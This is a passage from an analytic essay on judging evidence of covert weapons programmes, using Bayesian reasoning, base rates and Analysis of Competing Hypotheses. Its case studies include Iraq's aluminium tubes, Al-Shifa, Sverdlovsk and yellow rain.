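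Some of these features could have innocent explanations. Iraq said the filters stopped animal diseases from spreading, and it was a secretive state that had been at war for most of the 1980s. The false paperwork is harder to explain innocently, because a genuine feed producer has little reason to lie about where it will install a fermenter.

In April 1995 UNSCOM reported a "high risk" that Iraq had bought its biological supplies for weapons and had used some of them for that purpose. Iraq continued to deny this, and during talks at the end of May it refused to meet the commission's biological experts. The United Nations' October *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that on 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme, including large-scale production of two agents at Al Hakam, but still denied having put any agent into weapons.

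Hussein Kamel, the general who had run much of Iraq's weapons work, left for Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. It also declared that Al Hakam had produced 8,425 litres of anthrax and about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin in 1990.

Iraq confessed partly because of the arithmetic and partly because it wanted the Security Council to lift its sanctions. In May its deputy prime minister had offered to address the biological issue if the prospects for lifting them looked good. But the July admission came five weeks before the general left, and it covered production, which was exactly what the growth medium had pointed to. Iraq disclosed the filled weapons, which no import record could have revealed, only after he left.

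UNSCOM never completed a biological material balance for Iraq, and the United Nations (1999) said that none was possible because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. The Commonwealth Institute, an American research organisation, lists about 2,160 kg of growth medium among the items whose fate the inspectors could not verify. A former member of the programme later told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kg of medium Iraq had declared lost was used to make undeclared anthrax. The group could not confirm this, and it thought it very unlikely that Iraq had kept any of that anthrax until 2003. The missing medium was good evidence of what Iraq had grown by 1991, but a poor guide to what it still held twelve years later.

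### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. The Jordanian government seized the first shipment of about 2,000 that summer. The tubes were 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick and an anodised coating (Albright 2003, *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*).

The CIA believed that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to enrich it, possibly for a bomb. Its analysts pointed to the alloy, the tight limits on how far each tube could deviate from its specified size, and a resemblance to a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had developed in the 1950s. In April 2001 the agency told senior officials that the tubes had "little use" apart from enrichment, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*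 (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004).

The Energy Department, which builds America's centrifuges, objected the next day. Its experts found the tubes too narrow, too heavy and too long for centrifuges. The walls were three times too thick for good performance, and Iraq's own prototypes from before 1991 had used much wider tubes of better material. To make one bomb a year, Iraq would have needed up to 16,000 centrifuges built from these tubes and working together, and it had never built more than a dozen prototypes.

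These objections did not explain why Iraq wanted the tubes, but within weeks the department had found a use that fitted. In 1996 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had examined tubes that Iraq used as combustion chambers for small artillery rockets. Those tubes were identical to the ones Iraq now wanted in alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness. According to a Department of Energy assessment, Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 of the rocket tubes.

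| What Iraq did | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If they were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Chose 7075-T6 alloy | Strong enough, but a step back from its earlier materials | Same alloy as its declared rocket tubes |
| Specified 81 mm by 900 mm, with 3.3 mm walls | Too narrow, long and thick without rebuilding | Exact match |
| Asked for an anodised coating | Can react badly with uranium gas | Protects against corrosion |
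| Demanded tight tolerances | Wasted if it then rebuilt each tube | Stricter than rockets seemed to need |
| Bought in secret | Expected | Also expected, since it was breaking UN sanctions either way |
| Haggled over the price | Odd for an urgent bomb programme | Expected |

The tight tolerances were the CIA's best evidence, and the rocket explanation needed a special assumption to account for them. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, engineers outside the CIA proposed that unskilled designers who lack confidence try to copy a foreign rocket as exactly as they can, in this case the Italian Medusa, and so ask for high-quality tubes. After the war, Iraqi sources told investigators that the engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate, and sometimes just to look effective to a demanding boss. This explanation is not perfect, because Iraq also accepted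 rougher home-made tubes for the same rockets shortly before the war. But tight tolerances were a problem for the centrifuge explanation too. British experts found it "paradoxical" that Iraq would order such finely made tubes only to rebuild every one.

The CIA's view prevailed mainly because of how the US government handled the dispute. The agency prepared the president's daily briefings and largely controlled what senior officials read. Barstow and colleagues found that the agency wrote at least 15 reports on the tubes before the autumn of 2002, and that many never circulated to other agencies. Two reports that went to senior officials in March 2002 left out the Energy Department's dissent.

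The US Army's intelligence experts on conventional weapons then judged that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets, and the CIA took this as support from specialists. Those experts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had published them within the government. When a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications, the agency declined because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

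In October 2002 the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate. About ten agencies each had one vote, Albright writes, and those without centrifuge expertise far outnumbered those with it. A standing committee of nuclear specialists never evaluated the tubes. The Energy Department weakened its dissent by agreeing, on thinner evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

By then some analysts were treating the rockets as an Iraqi cover story. Analysts should consider that possibility, but a cover story is an extra assumption, so they should identify evidence they would expect from a cover story but not from a real rocket programme. These analysts instead treated the best evidence for rockets as further evidence of deceit. The Iraq Survey Group later found no sign of centrifuge work after 1991 and concluded that rockets best explained the tubes.

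### The trailers

After the invasion, the Americans could take suspicious equipment apart. In April and May 2003, coalition forces found two truck trailers in northern Iraq that carried tanks, pipes, compressors and a steel reactor vessel. On 28 May, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a white paper concluding that the trailers' "only consistent, logical purpose" was to produce biological agents, The Washington Times (2003) reported. The trailers matched the mobile germ factories that Iraqi defectors had described. Iraqi scientists said the trailers made hydrogen for artillery units' weather balloons, but the agencies dismissed this as a "cover story", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003).

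The US Army has a hydrogen generator mounted on a Humvee for its own weather balloons, as the trade site DefenceTalk noted during the dispute. The Defense Intelligence Agency's engineers concluded in June that making hydrogen was the most likely use. *The New York Times* reported that the engineers were angry with the CIA for publishing before they had finished.

The Iraq Survey Group then had fermentation specialists test both explanations part by part. A fermenter has to keep out every microbe except the one its operators want to grow. The reactor vessel and its equipment had none of the eleven features the specialists listed as critical, and adding ten of them would have meant major rebuilding. Even a working reactor of that size would have produced only about 100 litres of concentrated agent a week, too little to fill one missile warhead. Seven samples from the trailer contained no biological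 agent and no protein.

The trailer was clumsy but made sense as a hydrogen generator. Aluminium powder, sodium hydroxide and water react to produce hydrogen and a lot of heat, leaving aluminium hydroxide behind. The trailer had a powerful cooling system, a gas vent above the roof, spark-resistant lights and a lightning arrestor, and there was aluminium hydroxide at the bottom of the reactor. The investigators also obtained the contract, a letter about a late delivery, and complaints from the Republican Guard's artillery that the equipment was too bulky for the field. A forger might have invented the contract but is unlikely to have thought of inventing the complaints. According to the Iraq Inquiry's summary, the group concluded that Iraq had "almost certainly" built the trailers only to make hydrogen.

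The trailer's resemblance to the defectors' account was weak evidence of a weapons plant, because a hydrogen generator also has tanks, pipes and compressors. Parts that only a fermenter needs would have been stronger evidence, but the trailer did not have them.

### The soil at Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The US government said the factory was involved in making the nerve agent VX. Its main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA operative had taken outside the plant. Officials said the sample contained EMPTA, a VX ingredient. They also cited intercepted communications, according to Human Rights Watch. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported a further claim that Iraqi officials, probably including a leading figure in Iraq's chemical weapons programme, had attended the plant's opening in 1996.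 Sudan and Iraq denied that the plant had any role in chemical weapons.

Finding EMPTA, a VX ingredient, in the soil is much stronger evidence of a weapons plant than seeing a guarded fence, since very few drug factories would have any. But the sample showed at most that EMPTA had been at one spot on one day. It could point to an active weapons plant only if the laboratory had identified the chemical correctly, and some outside experts suspected it was a pesticide residue. The chemical also had to have come from the factory, not a neighbour or a passing truck, and to have no other plausible use. American officials said that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, but the international body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty disagreed, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), an outlet hostile to the strike.

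The work also had to be still going on in August. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that the US supposedly took the sample two months before the attack and had it analysed a month later. As Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out, the sample could show only that EMPTA had been there months earlier. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance that all four were right would be only about 41%. Even if all four were right, it would still be unclear whether the factory had made the chemical or only stored it.

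The US government released nothing to suggest that it had compared Al-Shifa with an ordinary drug factory. Officials at first said that the plant made no commercial medicines, when it was one of Sudan's main producers. This error suggests that they knew little about the plant's normal business, but it did not refute the accusation, because a working drug factory can also hide a nerve agent line.

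After the strike, the factory's owner hired Thomas Tullius, who chaired Boston University's chemistry department, to oversee new tests. Samples from 13 places contained neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). One sample came from the intact septic tank, which collected chemicals from the whole site. That result is hard to reconcile with regular production of EMPTA, but it is much weaker evidence against brief storage of a few sealed drums.

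Tullius was working for an interested party, and a neutral laboratory could have settled some of the doubts by testing the original soil. The US government refused to allow this and rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Doubts Cast in US Over Alleged Sudan CW-Precursor Factory* (1998) records that former president Jimmy Carter also asked for an independent inquiry. On the public evidence, the sample was a good reason to inspect the factory, but it fell well short of showing that the factory made weapons.

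### Why the inspectors did better

UNSCOM had a figure for the innocent use, based on hospital consumption data. Iraq had supplied the data itself, so it could not easily dispute them later. Nobody published a comparable figure for Al-Shifa. Figures for the innocent use of the tubes existed, precise to a tenth of a millimetre, but the army's analysts had not looked them up.

The cases also suggest that analysts need expertise in the alternative use as well as in the weapon. The CIA analyst who first championed the centrifuge theory had worked on centrifuges and could see how a strong tube might become a rotor. But judging whether Iraq had an ordinary reason to want that tube required knowing about its rockets. The army's analysts were supposed to have this knowledge, and their mistake did more damage than an amateur's would have because the CIA relied on their assessment.

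Access let UNSCOM follow up on Iraq's excuses. When Iraq blamed riots, the inspectors could ask which regions had received the medium, and when it blamed animal diseases, they could ask to see the ventilation plans. Access also takes time to use. The Americans had the trailers but still published before their own engineers had finished. When IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they investigated the tubes and concluded before the war that Iraq probably wanted them for rockets, but the CIA continued to say they were for centrifuges.

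## Where the starting probability comes from

Iraq was already a suspect when UN inspectors added up its growth medium. Monitoring more often starts with a long list of sites, nearly all of them innocent, and then even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 2,000 industrial sites, four of which hide weapons work, and a test flags 90% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 3.6 of the four covert sites and about 100 of the 1,996 innocent ones, so a flagged site has only about a 3.5% chance of being covert.

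The test's 90% is its chance of flagging each of the four covert sites, not the chance that a flagged site is covert. Most flagged sites are innocent. The test is still useful, because a flag raises the probability that a site is covert from 0.2% to 3.5%, and a site that passes has only about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being covert. If the flagged sites are then given a second, independent test with the same error rates, the probability rises to about 39% for those flagged again.

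| Sites remaining | Covert | Innocent | Chance that a remaining site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 4 | 1,996 | 0.2% |
| Flagged once | 3.6 | 99.8 | 3.5% |
| Flagged twice | 3.2 | 5.0 | 39% |
| Flagged three times | 2.9 | 0.25 | 92% |

Tests are independent in this sense if an innocent site that fails one is no more likely than other innocent sites to fail the next. A brewery might fail both a satellite test and a check of its purchases because it owns large fermenters, so the second result would add very little. An inspector who acts only on two flags also misses more covert sites, 19% instead of 10%.

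Making the test more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught all four covert sites but still wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent ones, a flagged site would have a 3.9% chance of being covert. To raise that to 50%, the inspector would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.2% or start with a list with a higher share of covert sites. If one site in 20 were covert, a site flagged once by the original test would have about a 49% chance of being covert.

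### Counting states that sought the bomb

In real cases, nobody knows how many covert sites there are, so an analyst has to estimate the starting probability from a base rate. This requires choosing a reference class, the set of comparable cases to count. Nuclear weapons offer some of the best data. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons.

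Even these totals depend on definitions and judgement. Another announcement of Bleek's paper gives 16 launches instead of 17. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of how the United States treats states that could build a bomb, counts 13 states that have had nuclear weapons. That count probably includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons without seeking them.

Other researchers count states with nuclear latency, the ability to enrich uranium or to reprocess spent reactor fuel into plutonium. These are the two ways of making the explosive material for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries had this ability at some time between 1939 and 2012, though these are not the same 31 countries that Bleek lists.

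Power reactors are much more common. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found 28 states that built or began building a power reactor and never sought weapons. He counts a state as seeking weapons if it took important steps towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. Seventeen states sought weapons between 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and 2009 (again, not quite the same 17 as Bleek's). Seven of them had no nuclear energy programme while they sought weapons. The other ten did, but only five of those had started the energy programme before seeking weapons.

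Dividing these counts gives very different starting probabilities:

| Reference class | States that sought weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States with a working power reactor before any weapons programme | 1 of 25 | 4% |
| All states | 17 of about 195 | 9% |
| States that began a power reactor before any weapons programme | 5 of 33 | 15% |
| The same states, plus those that began a reactor during a weapons programme | 10 of 38 | 26% |
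| States that could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium | 10 to 17 of 31 | 32–55% |
| States that explored a weapons programme | 17 of 31 | 55% |

The share for states that could enrich or reprocess is a range because the counts come from different datasets. All ten states that acquired weapons had to make their own bomb material, but some of the other seven may never have had a working plant.

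The prior thus ranges from 4% to 55%, and later evidence does not remove the difference. A signal that is five times as likely from a state seeking weapons as from one that isn't would raise a 4% prior to 17% and a 55% prior to 86%.

The right reference class depends on the question. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began their power reactors after their weapons programmes. An analyst who wants to predict whether a reactor will lead to a bomb should leave out these five countries and start near 15%. One who suspects that a country building a reactor already has a secret weapons programme should include them and start near 26%. An analyst who uses enrichment to choose the class cannot count the enrichment plant again as evidence.

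These shares are of states that ever sought weapons, but an analyst usually wants to know whether a state has a programme now. If there were an average of 150 states during the 56 years of Miller's data, a weapons programme began about once per 500 country-years. If each programme lasted ten years, about 2% of states would have had one at any given time.

Each plant also needs its own prior, separate from the country's. A country with one weapons plant may own several civilian ones, so the probability can be high for the country but low for any particular plant. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and records which ones had military purposes and which ones their owners may have built in secret.

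Carelessly defined classes also cause alarm. Sagan (2010) criticises Greenpeace's 2005 claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that fewer countries than that had ever been able to make the material for them.

### The record of American estimates

Analysts usually start from what intelligence agencies already believe, and rarely from a table like this one. They therefore need to know how often the agencies have been wrong, and in which direction.

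*Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examines the American record of estimating other countries' weapons programmes. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), called that record uneven because the United States had overestimated the progress of some programmes and underestimated others. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports counts that Montgomery presented in 2010 on how US intelligence judged 16 suspected weapons programmes, from Germany's in the 1940s to Iraq's in the 1990s. Montgomery found that it had exaggerated what nine of the countries could do, including Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had either underestimated the other seven or been about right.

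Montgomery blamed existing policy for many of the errors. American warnings about North Korea grew more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s, and he doubted the claim that the country had a uranium enrichment programme. But later in 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern centrifuge plant. The warning had been right at least about North Korea working on enrichment. Researchers who score old estimates may have to revise their scores when new facts come out.

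The choice of cases makes the record look worse than it was. Because Montgomery studied countries that had come under suspicion, his sample leaves out most of the states that analysts correctly judged not to want a bomb. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) includes such judgments, taken from the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates, from 1957 to 1966. Miller turned each judgment's wording into a probability and scored it as correct if it gave better than even odds to something that then happened, or worse than even odds to something that didn't, usually within ten years.

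The estimates also contained 54 judgments that were too vague to score, because they used words such as "could" or "might". Of the 199 that Miller could score, close to 80% were correct. The figure was about half in 1957 and 1958, but about 87% from 1960 to 1966. In the study's online appendix, the figure is 89% for a similar estimate from 1974, and the overall figure falls to 75% when the analysis uses Bleek's coding of who sought weapons.

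Most of the early errors were false alarms. Estimates from the 1950s wrongly predicted that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany would seek weapons, at least twice for each country. Predictions that analysts were certain of in 1957 and 1958 came true 43% of the time, compared with 94% in the 1960s.

The appendix also compares the analysts with someone who knew only the base rate. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the countries that US intelligence had identified as targets in 1958, the analysts of 1957 and 1958 scored 0.520, while forecasting the period's base rate every time would have scored 0.243. In the 1960s the analysts scored 0.065, compared with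 0.230 for the base rate. The comparison somewhat favours the base rates, since nobody could have known them exactly in advance, but it suggests that an analyst who knows little about a country should stay close to the base rate, and that one who knows the country well can forecast much better than the base rate does.

Alex Bollfrass compared the agencies of several countries and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Montgomery. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, he reported that well over 90% of American and British estimates were correct, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Bollfrass scored many individual estimates while Montgomery gave each country a single verdict.

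Scoring rules can also make the agencies' predictions look better than they were. British intelligence predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability over the next five years. India exploded its first device five years and four months later, so the prediction counts as correct, though it was not much use as a warning.

In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (2021), Bollfrass examined American, British and West German estimates of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programs. Clear overestimates were a minority, and agencies tended to exaggerate only when they expected an arms race. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts estimated that India could build about a dozen weapons by 1970. India did not have an arsenal of that kind for another two decades.

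These studies give an analyst more reason to check whether the agency behind an official estimate expected one country to copy another. They don't justify raising or lowering every estimate by a standard amount.

Individual officials seem prone to false alarms. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected over 60,000 probability judgments from national security officials and found that the officials were overconfident and especially likely to judge that something was true when it wasn't. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

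### Objections to base rates

All these reference classes are small. Five of 33 is 15%, but if the 33 states were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 31%. Reclassifying a single state can also change the rates substantially. Miller doubts whether Iran belongs among the five, because it had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began. Argentina was the only state with a working power reactor before its weapons programme, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Without Argentina, the 4% in the table falls to zero, which would not be a sensible prior. The problem is worse for AI, where there are no resolved covert cases to count.

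Hidden programmes are also missing from the data. Miller cites Scott Kemp's finding that most countries that developed gas centrifuges on their own did so undetected. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq", partly because it assumed that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon, and the world learned how far the programme had got largely because Iraq lost the war.

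But only a large number of hidden programmes would change the figure for states much. If historians had missed as many programmes as they found, the share of all states that sought weapons would rise from 9% to 17%, a smaller change than the choice of reference class can make. The objection is stronger for individual sites, because a small centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a national programme, and for recent years, because their archives have not yet opened.

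Incentives have also changed since many of these states made their decisions. According to Miller, energy programmes rarely lead to weapons partly because governments feared they would. A state with reactors attracts inspectors and spies, and sanctions could cut off its fuel. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards (international inspection and accounting) on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, and the main group of supplier states did the same in 1992. The low base rate is therefore partly a result of monitoring, so it would be a mistake to use it as a reason to stop monitoring.

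The innocent reasons for enriching uranium also change over time. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment plants as protection against supply shocks. If many of them build these plants, the share of enriching states that want a bomb should fall below the historical figure.

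Critics of reference classes also rightly argue that a proven cheat should not get an average state's prior. The analyst can account for this by using a class of states that have cheated before, or by treating the record as evidence and multiplying the odds. But past cheating doesn't settle whether a programme exists today, as Iraq showed. Seven of Bleek's 17 states launched weapons programmes and never acquired a deliverable weapon.

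Despite these problems, it is better to state the prior as a number, so that other people can examine it. An analyst who says only that a plant is "probably" military has still used a prior. Suppose two analysts accept the same test, with a likelihood ratio of 18, but one starts at 10% and the other at 50%. They end at 67% and 95%. If they state their priors, they can see that they disagree about which comparable cases to count, and can argue about that instead of perhaps spending months arguing over the test.

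Stating a probability in words instead of numbers also loses information. Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Precision*, rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended for intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. A prior for a secret weapons plant may not be as good as these forecasts, because suspicions about such plants, unlike most forecasting questions, often don't get a clear answer. An analyst can allow for this by giving a range for the prior and working out the result at both ends.

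### What treaty membership is worth

Joining a treaty should lower the prior probability that a state has a covert weapons program if the treaty makes cheating harder or riskier. A state that wants a bomb has more reason to avoid inspectors than one that doesn't, so accepting them is a sign that a state isn't seeking one. Bollfrass found that stricter inspection tended to go with more accurate intelligence, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of declared plants.

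A signature alone is weaker evidence, because almost every state has signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Crevar (2024), in *A Quantitative Risk Assessment for the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, notes that only four of the world's 195 nations have never signed: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does. Of the roughly 186 members barred from having them, at least five, or about 3%, sought them while they belonged to the treaty (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria). Membership therefore lowers the probability somewhat from the 9% for all states, and refusal to sign raises it a great deal. Bollfrass likewise found that analysts learned from the restrictions governments refused, because the refusals suggested which options those governments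 wanted to keep.

Treaty membership should hardly lower the prior when the treaty has no means of verification. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Membership in the NPT is also weak evidence about the purpose of a declared enrichment plant, because the treaty guarantees members the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a member can build such a plant openly while concealing what it is for. Miller points out that enrichment and reprocessing are hard to justify economically for a country with only a few reactors. For such a country, the analyst should consider the economics before giving the signature much weight.

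A state's refusal to accept treaties or inspections can also mislead analysts. Argentina resisted both the NPT and inspections, and in 1978 it began a uranium enrichment plant. Only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. Bollfrass notes that the plant's layout did not suit the production of bomb-grade uranium, and he thinks Argentina probably wanted the fuel for ships or submarines. But an analyst who had discovered the plant would have had good reason to suspect that it was for a bomb.

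## Comparing hypotheses and combining signals

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to one signal and two explanations. Real cases may have a dozen signals and several explanations, and the correct explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. The best-known procedure for such cases is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer thought analysts usually picked the explanation that seemed most likely, found plenty of evidence that fitted it, and stopped there, without noticing that most of this evidence fitted other explanations too.

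The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark how well it fits each hypothesis.
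4. Reword or add hypotheses where necessary, and remove items that don't help to separate them.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove that hypothesis. The one with the fewest clashes is provisionally the likeliest.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future observations that would change the judgement.

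Heuer considered step 3 the most important and the one analysts were most likely to get wrong. In this step, they compare how well each item of evidence fits the rival explanations, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. He suggested writing a probability in each cell of the matrix, though most users write pluses and minuses. In step 5 the minuses matter more, because anyone can list many facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis, while one clear inconsistency may be enough to reject it. He accepted that counting minuses ranks the hypotheses only roughly and that the analyst still has to decide.

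### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. When the US government asked about the deaths in 1980, Soviet officials replied that people had caught the disease from infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that anthrax had escaped into the air from a military laboratory in the city, which would have been strong evidence of a secret weapons programme.

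The matrix below compares the two explanations. A plus means the item fits the explanation, a minus means it fits badly, and a double minus means it fits very badly.

| Evidence | Public by | Infected meat | Airborne release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspected germ-weapons laboratory stood in the same city | 1980 | − | + |
| Officials blamed meat and warned people about it | 1980 | + | + |
| Second-hand reports described deaths from lung infection | 1980 | − | + |
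| People kept falling ill for several weeks | 1980 | + | − |
| Autopsies of 42 victims pointed to infection through the lungs | 1993 | −− | + |
| Most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory | 1994 | −− | + |
| Animals had died along the same line outside the city | 1994 | − | + |

Step 4 removes the official warnings, because a government hiding an accident would also have blamed meat. On the other 1980 evidence, meat has two minuses and a release has one, so a release is slightly ahead. The minus against a release was a serious objection at the time, because many experts believed that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within days. On that view, a single cloud should not have kept producing new cases for weeks, whereas infected meat might stay in kitchens and freezers for a long time.

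We can fill the cells with invented numbers to see how much depended on this belief. Suppose that the laboratory's presence favours a release by 20 to 1, since few natural outbreaks happen beside such a place, and that the reports of lung infection favour it by 3 to 1. If the long run of cases favours meat by 8 to 1, the combined ratio is 20 × 3 / 8 = 7.5 in favour of a release. An analyst who began with odds of 1 to 10, because natural outbreaks are far more common than laboratory accidents, would end with a 43% probability of a release.

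The belief about timing was wrong, and Step 6 is meant to find assumptions like it. Inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before causing disease, as experiments on monkeys had indicated in the 1950s. If the long run of cases therefore favours neither explanation, the combined ratio becomes 60 and the same analyst ends at 86%.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, advised the CIA on the outbreak in 1980 and for years found the meat explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes after the KGB confiscated the hospital records. They published their autopsy findings with two colleagues in 1993.

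Meselson, Jeanne Guillemin and five colleagues published their map in *Science* in 1994. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Most had lived or worked in a strip about 4 km long that ran from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 km away. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first patients fell ill.

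A trader who sold bad meat in only one district could explain a cluster of deaths, but not why the cluster lined up with the wind or why it included army reservists who had come into the area only for daytime classes. None of the identified patients was under 24, which is odd for both meat and a cloud, since families eat together and children breathe the same air as adults. An analyst should count the age pattern against both explanations rather than use it to choose between them.

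Anyone doing step 8 well in 1980 would have listed autopsy results, the victims' homes and workplaces, and wind data. The weather records were available all along, but they were of little use until somebody knew where the victims had been.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that fungal poisons called trichothecenes had been used as weapons in Laos and Cambodia. The United States blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. They had brought out leaves with yellow spots, and an American laboratory had reported finding the poisons on a vegetation sample.

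An analyst might have listed three hypotheses: an attack with fungal poisons, an attack with some other chemical, and refugees who were mistaken or lying. All three were wrong about the spots on the leaves. But if the analyst compared only these three, the spots would have seemed to be excellent evidence of an attack, because a made-up story doesn't leave marks on leaves.

In 1983 Meselson and several colleagues, including the bee specialist Thomas Seeley, proposed that the yellow rain was bee droppings. The spots consisted largely of pollen from local plants, and many of the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Wild Asian honeybees sometimes leave their nests together and defecate in flight, too high for people on the ground to notice them. Meselson and Seeley were caught in one of these showers in Thailand in 1984. Chinese scientists had already traced a fall of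 yellow rain in Jiangsu province to bees and published the explanation in 1977.

Once the matrix includes a column for bees, the spots are no longer evidence of an attack, since bees would produce them whether or not anyone was using poison. The digested pollen counts strongly against a weapon. American officials suggested that the attackers had added pollen to help the poison stay in the lungs, but this added assumption doesn't explain why the pollen had already been digested. British government chemists and a US Army laboratory tested other samples and could not confirm that they contained the poisons.

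The bees do not explain the refugees' illnesses, though disease was common among people fleeing through the jungle. Some researchers still think that attacks of some kind took place, and Washington never withdrew the accusation, although the physical evidence for it had largely been discredited.

ACH could have helped only at step 1, when analysts list the hypotheses, and only if one of them knew about bees. A matrix ranks only the hypotheses in it, so one will rank first even if they are all poor. One precaution is to include a column for "something else" and give it more weight whenever a piece of evidence fits every named hypothesis badly, as the pollen did.

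### Experiments on the method

A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and official American and British manuals recommend ACH. Hardly anyone had tested whether it made judgements more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half were trained in ACH and had to use it, while the rest worked however they liked.

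The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of those characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

The ACH users' probabilities were wrong by 0.26 on average and the other group's by 0.21, while random guesses would have been wrong by 0.33. The difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from an advantage of 0.02 for ACH to a disadvantage of 0.11, so the trial is consistent with a small benefit from ACH but not a large one. Both groups' probabilities for the four tribes also added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

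ACH users were much better at recognising which characteristics were informative. Their usefulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But ACH users whose ratings were accurate judged the tribes no more accurately than those whose ratings were poor.

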